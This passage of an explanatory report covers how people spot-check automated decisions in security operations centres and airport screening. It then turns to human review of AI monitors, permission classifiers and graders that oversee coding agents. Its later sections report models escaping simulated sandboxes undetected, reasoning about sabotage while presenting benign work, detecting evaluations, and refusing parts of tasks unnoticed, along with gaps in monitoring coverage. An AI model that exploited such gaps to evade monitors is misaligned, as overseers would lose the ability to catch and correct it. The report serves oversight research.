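In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a more refined version that also favours suspicious cases within each group. They compared methods by the average squared error of their estimates for the same number of checks. On a company's data set of 342,035 cases, in which the software was wrong 0.44% of the time, their method was about six times as efficient as random sampling with 500 checks, and on images of handwritten digits it was about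 nine times as efficient. But on a small set of breast-cancer data, choosing cases by score without dividing them into groups did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores were a poor guide to the errors.

Even the 0.44% error rate is about eight times the share of missed attacks among the SOC's closed alerts. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also assume that reviewers are always right, so the gains they report would not make up for a careless reviewer.

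Confident errors are a particular concern in security because attackers try to make their activity look ordinary. If an attack succeeds because it closely resembles a nightly backup, that resemblance may also give it a very safe score. Stratified sampling is still probably the better choice for most SOCs, but they should reserve a reasonable number of checks for alerts that the machine scored with high confidence.

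Choosing cases more cleverly can't remove this trade-off. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a lower limit on the number of checks needed for a guarantee that holds wherever the missed cases are, even if the auditor chooses each case based on what she has found so far. Suppose the SOC wants to be 95% confident that the machine missed fewer than five attacks, and wants the audit to succeed in 95% of the weeks when it missed none. Any valid method needs an average of at least 1,620 checks in those weeks, and simple random sampling needs about 4,050. A SOC that meets both targets with an average below 1,620 is relying on the machine's scores to indicate where its mistakes are.

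### What a year of spot checks can show

A SOC can also combine its weekly samples. Over a year, it will make 9,360 checks, and a perfect reviewer will find about five attacks. If she finds exactly five, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 11 missed attacks a week. The machine's sensitivity is then between 80% and 97%, which is a useful result for three-quarters of one analyst's time.

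That calculation treats the whole year as one sample, so it describes the machine's average performance and could hide a recent decline. Suppose an update makes the machine miss 25 of the 50 attacks each week instead of five. A perfect reviewer will still find nothing in 60% of weeks. The SOC will have to wait six weeks for a 95% chance that she has found at least one attack, and by then the machine will have closed 150 attacks. If she recognises only half of the attacks she sees, the wait is 12 weeks. Finding one attack wouldn't prove that the machine had got worse, since without the update she would still expect to find one every ten weeks, or every 20 if she recognises half.

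The first wrongly closed case a spot check finds may still be valuable if it leads the SOC to a class of alerts the machine handles wrongly. But at such a low base rate, spot-checking is mainly a slow and imprecise way to measure the machine's performance, and a SOC can't rely on it to stop particular attacks. The SOC will probably learn of many attacks from users or other sources, as the Illinois SOC did.

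## Which ways of organising review keep people checking?

To interpret its spot checks, a SOC needs to know what share of attacks its reviewers recognise, and that share must stay reasonably high for the checks to be worth making. Organisations have tried planting known threats in the work, hiding or explaining the machine's verdict, holding reviewers to account, limiting caseloads, and having people do some of the work by hand. Planted threats are probably the best way to measure whether people are checking. Asking people to think about a case before they see the machine's verdict can make them less likely to follow wrong advice, but newer trials of similar designs have been disappointing.

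### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images of luggage for bombs and weapons that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, a form of seeded case. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a threat to the picture of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener presses the alarm button. If she does, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake, and if it was, she examines the bag again without the fake image. Airports usually add fake threats to between 1% and 4% of bags, and EU rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many of them.

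*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests, so the fakes are a useful measure. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the covert items, of which they caught 79%. A SOC should likewise expect scores on seeded cases to somewhat overstate how well its reviewers catch real threats.

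In the first six months, about 100 fakes per screener were enough to tell stronger screeners from weaker ones with modest reliability. By the last six months, this took 189 fakes, because most screeners scored so highly that their results hardly differed. A busy screener sees that many fakes within months. A SOC analyst who spends ten minutes on each alert would need nearly 17 hours to review 100 seeded cases, so a SOC will learn how well its team is doing long before it can judge any one analyst fairly.

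It is less clear whether seeded cases make people better at finding real threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to stop people missing rare targets. The only one that worked was to insert bursts of frequent targets and tell people whether they had answered correctly, and this also increased false alarms. In that experiment, which Chen and Howe (2016) describe in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people searched 1,000 luggage images, 2% of which contained a threat, with ten bursts of 40 images in which half contained one. They missed no larger a share of the rare threats than of the frequent ones. However, other experiments suggest that a burst's effect wears off within a few dozen images.

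Chen and Howe then tested whether fake tumours could replace the second reader in breast screening. Students searched simulated scans in which the fakes raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, the students found more of the real targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. The students had become more willing to call a spot a tumour, but no better at telling tumours from harmless spots, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. In earlier studies, though, bursts of frequent targets made airport screeners and people who examine cervical smears better at telling targets from harmless items.

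A SOC may still want reviewers of closed alerts to use a lower criterion, if it has time to investigate the extra false alarms.

Seeded cases fail if people learn to recognise them. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with it in a bag. Screeners who look for such flaws can improve their scores without getting better at finding real threats. Buser and colleagues found that scores rose over four years, but could not tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

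A screener who has only ever found fake threats may assume that a suspicious bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend continuing covert tests as well.

Convincing fakes are probably harder to make in a SOC, because an analyst who opens a seeded alert will look for traces of the attack in other logs. An alert copied from last year will look false if the computer it names no longer exists. The SOC could have its own testers run a harmless version of an attack, which would leave real traces, but this would cost much more than copying an old alert.

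### Judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a case before they accept a machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave suggestions with explanations. The three designs made participants answer before they saw the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Other participants saw the suggestion at once or had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people.

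| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |

When the AI was wrong, people using designs that forced them to think chose correctly more than three times as often as other AI users, but still much less often than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the figures, they did slightly worse when the AI was right, choosing correctly about 67% of the time instead of 72%. In AI triage, where the AI is nearly always right, that loss could outweigh the gain unless missed attacks do much more harm than false alarms.

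Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A commentator quoted in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, expected professionals in fields such as medicine to tolerate the inconvenience better than consumers would. Radiologists in Germany's screening programme used a similar design that showed a warning only after the radiologist had judged a scan harmless.

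Newer trials give less reason for confidence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written drafts and the plans behind them. Three of the five drafts contained planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both, while a comparison group answered none. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but no group differed significantly from the comparison group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions group even seemed less accurate than the comparison group. Participants found the questions about changed steps more helpful, but those who answered only these questions accepted the most faulty drafts.

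*AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Forcing people to pause or answer a question may achieve little if they have no good way to tell whether the AI is right.

The timing of the AI's assessment can also have mixed effects. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. In one, people who saw an AI's assessment of a defendant's guilt before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. In another, doctors who judged first sometimes kept their own mistaken judgments when the AI disagreed, and became too trusting when it agreed.

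The strictest version is blind review, in which the analyst decides without seeing the AI's verdict. This takes the full ten minutes per alert, with no time saved by the AI's summary. Even the 30-second wait would add more than eight hours a week across 1,000 escalated cases. A SOC probably has time for blind review only on a sample of alerts.

Hiding the verdict is also pointless if the reviewer can guess it. If an analyst knows that all her alerts come from closed cases, she can tell that the AI classified them as harmless. The SOC has to mix in escalated cases and seeded attacks, and remove anything that shows which group an alert came from.

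### Explanations that make checking cheap

Explanations of an AI's reasoning are meant to help reviewers find its flaws, but Romeo and Conti conclude that they often make people more comfortable with a system without making their decisions more accurate. In a study of 92 radiologists, coloured maps of suspicious areas improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong. The radiologists probably concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

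Changing how detailed the explanations are does not reliably solve this. Romeo and Conti describe one study in which complex explanations overloaded people choosing between job candidates, and another in which very simple ones misled psychiatrists choosing antidepressants. People may also treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent.

*Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* argues that people decide strategically whether an explanation is worth the effort. The experiments used mazes, where checking a suggested route is usually much easier than finding one. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits the earlier inequality, in which people check more when checking takes less effort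 (a lower *c*).

Suppose the machine closes an alert about a large file transfer and writes that it "resembles normal activity". To check this, the analyst has to find out what is normal for that computer, which is most of the original job. If the machine instead writes that the transfer is the nightly backup and links to the backup schedule, she can compare the times and addresses in a few seconds. The screenshots in the university SOC made checking easier in a similar way.

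This is consistent with the case for forcing people to think, because forcing is meant to make the analyst start checking and a good explanation lets her finish sooner. But, as with the screenshots, she can check only what the explanation covers. If an intruder has hidden stolen files in a backup, matching times and addresses may make her more confident about that backup.

Displaying the machine's uncertainty has a similar weakness. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that such displays affect how much people rely on AI, but that a language model's uncertainty is still hard to calculate reliably. One version of Buçinca and colleagues' system showed people the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low, but they did not do significantly better than people who saw only an explanation. If the machine is confident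 when it wrongly closes an alert about a real attack, the display will reassure the reviewer when she should be suspicious. It seems safer to use the uncertainty score to choose which closed alerts she reviews, and to hide it while she judges them.

### What reviewers have to answer for

Evidence on accountability seems contradictory because the effect depends on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared several kinds of accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Making them answer for other things, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit.

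Romeo and Conti are more pessimistic and say that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. They cite an experiment in which 93 people chose between job candidates with an AI's help. Stressing participants' responsibility did not make them check more, but telling them that the AI could make mistakes did. But their review leaves out the 2000 experiment because it covers only studies published since 2015. Mosier and colleagues also found no improvement among the pilots they made accountable. Vague reminders of responsibility probably achieve little, while having to answer for specific decisions may help.

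A SOC that ranks analysts by how many alerts they clear holds them accountable for speed, as Cigna did with its monthly scorecard. If it judged them only on missed attacks, an analyst could protect herself by flagging everything. The SOC can score both misses and false alarms by using seeded attacks along with ordinary harmless alerts. It should still be cautious about punishing anyone for a low score, since an individual's score will be unreliable for months.

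The law can also give organisations a reason to prefer one kind of review. AJMC (2026) reports an experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan once, knowing about the AI's warning, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. The extra reading helped the defence even though the radiologist still missed the bleed, so a hospital might adopt a first reading without AI to protect itself in court.

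### Fewer cases, and some without the machine

Even a reviewer with a strong reason to check needs time to do it. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes. Romeo and Conti describe a 40-person experiment in which less time for the final decision made people more likely to follow an AI's suggestion, although the effect depended on the task.

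At ten minutes each, an analyst can review 48 alerts in an eight-hour day. If she used to approve 300 at the end of a shift, a limit of 48 leaves 252 that nobody has checked. The SOC must then hire more people, ask for fewer reviews, or record those alerts as unreviewed. Recording them as unreviewed adds no protection, but it is more honest than approving them without checking. A limit can also fail if other work fills the time it was supposed to free.

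Another remedy is to have people do the automated task themselves from time to time. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulation while an automated routine monitored the engines. Some participants took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes before the routine resumed. Afterwards, they caught more of the routine's failures than people who had never taken over. Taking over may have reminded them what to look for, or just interrupted a monotonous task.

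A ten-minute break from automation in a laboratory is weak evidence about analysts who use AI triage for years. But regular manual work could also preserve skills and let recruits see ordinary harmless alerts. It takes a lot of time, since an analyst sorting by hand will get through only 24 alerts in half a day. To practise the skills that the airline pilots had trouble with, she should investigate each alert from the raw logs instead of only guessing whether it is suspicious.

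### An illustrative week with 40 hours of review

Suppose the hypothetical SOC has five analysts. Each spends four days a week deciding escalated cases and one day on review, which gives the SOC 40 hours of review time a week. The analysts get through 960 of the 1,000 escalated cases in their four days, leaving 40 unread. This only illustrates how the SOC might use the 40 hours, and nobody has tested this combination.

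| Work | Alerts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unread escalated cases | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Blind second review of escalated cases that another analyst dismissed | 80 | 13 hours 20 minutes |
| Seeded attacks, including 20 minutes to prepare each one | 20 | 10 hours |
| Random checks of closed cases | 60 | 10 hours |

The unread escalated cases come first because they contain an average of 1.8 real threats, far more per hour than any other group.

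The second review gets the most time because it can catch people's mistakes as well as give them practice working without AI. If analysts recognise 80% of the real threats among the escalated cases, they wrongly dismiss eight or nine a week. The 80 cases in the second review will contain 0.75 of these missed threats on average. If the second analyst recognises half of them, she will find one about every three weeks.

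The 20 attacks seeded each week show how well the reviewers are doing. After five weeks, the team will have judged 100. If it has caught 80, its true detection rate for attacks like these is probably between 71% and 87%. Each analyst sees only four a week, so it would take her about six months to reach 100.

The SOC can use the random checks to estimate how many attacks the machine misses, but it would have to combine many weeks of them, because even if 60 checks found no missed attacks, there could still be up to 450 in a week. Spending all 40 hours on random checks would improve the estimate but leave easily detectable threats undiscovered among the escalated cases. After a software update, the SOC could temporarily move some hours from the second review to the random checks.

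The analysts would see the second reviews, seeded attacks and random checks in a single set of 160 alerts, without the machine's verdict or a colleague's. About one in eight would be a seeded attack, so the analysts would have a reason to keep looking. Nobody should receive an alert she dismissed earlier or a seeded attack she prepared. If the analysts start to recognise the seeded attacks, the SOC should replace those attacks before it trusts the scores.

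## Where do people already spot-check AI that oversees other AI?

AI developers have a problem much like the SOC's. Their AI agents write code, run commands and search the web faster than anyone can follow, so the developers use other AI systems to monitor them. Usually, a monitor reads an agent's actions or output and flags some of them, and people review the flags and perhaps a sample of the rest. Anything the monitor doesn't flag is in effect a closed case.

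AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal from the testing company Apollo Research. AI systems also grade models' answers and decide what a coding agent may do on a user's computer. Developers have published a fair amount about how well these systems perform, but much less about the people who check them.

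### What a high agreement rate can hide

A grader is an AI system that scores another system's output. Developers use graders in both testing and training. Mistakes in training can do lasting harm because the model learns whatever earns a high score. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, a model graded coding sessions from 0 to 10 on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The article doesn't mention anyone checking a sample of the grades.

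People can check a grader by scoring some of the same outputs themselves. The simplest result to report is the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which the person and the grader reach the same verdict. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 answers and correctly identifies ten serious failures. The table compares her verdicts with those of two hypothetical graders.

| | Mediocre grader | Grader that passes everything |
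|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Good answers wrongly failed | 6 of 990 | 0 of 990 |
| Agreement with the auditor | 98.8% | 99.0% |
| Sensitivity × specificity | 0.40 | 0 |

The useless grader agrees with the auditor more often. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, avoids this problem by scoring monitors on the product in the last row. A monitor that never flags anything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25 no matter how rare failures are.

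That score doesn't measure how much work the monitor creates for people. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity scores 0.89, but it will raise about 11 false alarms for each failure it catches if one output in 1,000 is a failure.

Small audits are also uninformative. If the auditor read only 100 answers, there would be about a 30% chance that she agreed with the mediocre grader on all of them. Her sample would contain one failure on average, so she could hardly estimate how many failures the grader misses. She should also review the answers without seeing the grades, so that they don't influence her.

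Developers can get round the shortage of failures by writing tests with known answers, so people do their checking in advance, when they prepare the answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes tasks that have only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematical problem that can only be solved with one of certain theorems. Human experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In other tests, the researchers can reliably measure whether a model cheated on a coding task, then see whether the monitor detected it.

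A grader may also agree with its auditor because both were fooled. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found cheating in all its tests of what models can do. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited the task or its environment. If the grader and the auditor look only at the finished work, both may pass it.

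### Users who approved almost every command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August, the company put the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence, but many users had also chosen not to see the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the software not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

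Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans compared with 3% of its individual requests, so they seemed more careful when reviewing plans. A plan is a single decision with obvious consequences, while requests may come dozens of times a day and interrupt other work. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean they caught more errors.

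Anthropic therefore tested people with seeded cases. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the commands to an AI classifier meant to replace manual approval. The table shows the results, including some figures calculated from Anthropic's totals.

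| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed ones were harder to recognise. If both had to approve a command before it ran, they would have blocked 943 dangerous commands, six more than the classifier alone.

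The testers did not see the classifier's verdicts, so deference to it can't explain these results. Their attention seems to have faded, though. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. This fits the earlier experiments on complacency, although the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

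Real users might do better because their own code is at risk, or worse because nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. The company was also making the case for its new default. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6% is far too low for routine approval to count as a strong safeguard.

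### What the classifier decides and what it misses

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude subscriptions in August 2026. In this mode, the software decides most requests without the user. It allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those later. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first is quick and errs towards blocking, and the second reconsiders only what the first has flagged.

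The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. The second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, which is a sensible precaution against the persuasive but wrong explanations that worried the SOC practitioners. It removed the results mainly because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. Without the results, the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as the name of a job to delete, or made it up.

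The share of dangerous actions the classifier misses varies greatly from test to test. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much worse results than Anthropic's own.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 commands shown to the paid testers | 11% |
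| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |
| Outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios | 81% |

The outside test deliberately used requests that left it unclear what the user had authorised, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which never reached the classifier, so a user who knew only the classifier's accuracy would overestimate how well she was protected.

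Anthropic's most realistic test uses 52 real actions, a sample so small that the true miss rate for similar actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The test therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at catching. A SOC would have the same problem if it tested its AI only on attacks it already knew about.

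In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Like the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, an attentive user would have information that the automated system lacks, because she would know what she had meant.

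The classifier returns control to the user if it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Otherwise, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The user therefore sees some of the blocked actions, but nothing prompts her to look at the actions the classifier wrongly allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

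The company also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users could choose the mode and an AI grader judged the harm.

Other companies have made similar changes. The coding tool Cursor has an AI reviewer partly because people stop reading carefully after enough repeated requests, as Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. OpenAI's Codex also has a separate agent that can decide approvals, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

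### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

People can also oversee an agent by watching it work and stopping it when something looks wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how users' habits change with experience. New users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the study.

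The two changes are compatible. New users who approve each action have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request. Users who have turned off the requests have to interrupt to change what the agent is doing. The rise in interruptions therefore suggests that experienced users still pay some attention.

The increase in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users oversee the agent well. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the increase small compared with the freedom that users gave the agent. Like an override rate, an interruption rate doesn't measure whether people stepped in at the right moments. A user may interrupt because the agent is about to delete a database, or because she wants to rename a button. People who have completed 750 sessions may also have been more capable from the start than those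 who gave up after ten.

### Monitoring agents inside the company

Anthropic's own agents work on the company's code and computers, where a mistake could do more damage than on a customer's laptop. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the share of this internal activity that AI monitors read.

| Internal activity | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
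| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other activity with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

About half of the text from agent software at some point reaches the monitor that reads both prompt and output. A second stage then filters out false alarms and passes about 50 trajectories (records of what an agent did on a task) a week to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems for review.

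Even at half an hour each, fifty reviews a week would take 25 hours, so the reviewers can probably examine each flagged trajectory properly, unlike Cigna's doctors or a developer facing her fiftieth permission request. But the workload is small because the monitors dismiss nearly everything. As with escalated alerts, reviewers can't tell from the flagged trajectories how many problems are in the ones the monitors dismissed.

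Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how often these reviewers are right, or whether it tests them with seeded cases. It is also unclear whether anyone regularly reads a random sample of the trajectories that the monitors pass. Anthropic lists informal monitoring by employees, checks on proposed code changes and ordinary security monitoring as further safeguards, so problems can be found in other ways.

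Claude agents refused parts of a task without their operators noticing, and a manual review discovered this three days later, according to Webull, an investment platform that summarised Anthropic's disclosures. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists another lapse from the August report, in which agents with access to sensitive resources worked without restrictions or monitoring, so reviewers could not have caught any problems through monitoring.

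A monitor can also fail to pass on what it finds. About 50,000 people who worked for Anthropic's outside vendors could use its models with the blocking of dangerous biological content turned off. The same setting also turned off logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the number of exchanges at roughly 133 million. A reviewer can't tell from an empty queue whether nothing is wrong or the system has failed. An occasional seeded test case would reveal which it was.

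Searching old records is possible but slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for cases where models had reached the open internet. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for closer review. Reading each for one minute would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic used its own models to investigate them. The search did not find an incident from January until August.

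Monika_j and Hobbhahn want independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test specific claims about monitoring. The first two claims are that monitors cover every setting where the company uses agents internally, and that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Apollo would benefit commercially if this kind of testing became standard, but outside testers would have less reason than the developer to accept a reassuring answer.

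### Can AI help people judge AI output?

People who review long trajectories or complicated code may need AI to help them understand the material. This help could improve their judgement, or they could end up deferring to that AI too.

OpenAI tested an early version of the idea in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that pointed out errors in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues had people insert bugs into code, then compared how well human and AI critics found them. People working with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The person mainly helped by removing the critic's false alarms, which is also what reviewers of escalated alerts do. Models have since improved so much that the experiment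 is a poor guide to how large the benefit would be today.

A later Google DeepMind experiment suggests that the kind of help matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people fact-checking AI output. An AI assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, its confidence and an explanation. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it. The university SOC analysts likewise accepted their assistant's evidence more readily than its conclusions.

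The DeepMind researchers also got better results by combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence than by using either alone. Like stratified spot checks, this method helps less when the AI is confident and wrong.

Checking a fact takes much less reading than following an agent through hours of work. A reviewer can compare a claim with a search result, but to test a summary of a long trajectory, she has to find the steps that the summary left out. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, questions about an AI's plan did not significantly help people reject faulty drafts, which is a reason to expect that checking summaries will be harder than checking facts.

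### What monitors can still see

Monitors look for evidence in an agent's actions and in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. This reasoning can be valuable because an action may look harmless until one knows its purpose. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model sometimes reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as benign.

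AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. AISI had warned of this in May in *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 interviews with experts. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the December findings, that some of the changes came faster than they expected.

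Models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when researchers tell them to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

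AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs when it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the result measures what the model could do rather than how often it would do it.

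Monitors still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. A monitor is therefore more likely to notice an agent that spends hours planning how to break into a system than one that makes a single improper change it can plan without writing anything down. The second case is also harder for a human reviewer, because there is less in the record to read.

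Developers' findings agree with AISI's. OpenAI described "a substantial decrease" in GPT-6 Astra's chain-of-thought monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, the basic aim of their initial training. Some later training can also make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

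Models' awareness of being tested makes these results harder to interpret. In one AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less when told that a monitor was watching. A developer can use seeded cases to test whether its monitor recognises bad behaviour, but an agent that suspects a test may not behave as it would at work. The developer would then also need someone to read samples of the agent's ordinary work.

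## How far does the evidence carry over to AI overseeing AI?

Developers have published little about how well people check AI monitors, so the case for expecting those checks to weaken rests mostly on evidence from other fields. The argument goes like this:

1. People who check a machine tend to miss more of its errors when errors are rare, the machine is usually right, there are many cases to get through and other work is waiting.
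2. People who check AI monitors work under these conditions.
3. Nothing about AI agents and monitors makes up for this.
4. So people who check AI monitors will miss many of the errors they are there to catch.

The first premise holds in many settings but not all. Students in flight simulators neglected their gauges, for example, while Allegheny County's screeners resisted faulty scores. The second premise is mostly right, and the third is the weakest, because AI oversight is easier than older kinds of checking in some ways and harder in others.

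### Rare failures, many runs and little time

Unsafe runs are probably rare in ordinary use, so a reviewer who samples unflagged runs will nearly always find that the monitor was right, even if the monitor is poor. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that language models often misclassified both violations and compliant behaviour when judging long logs of an agent's actions.

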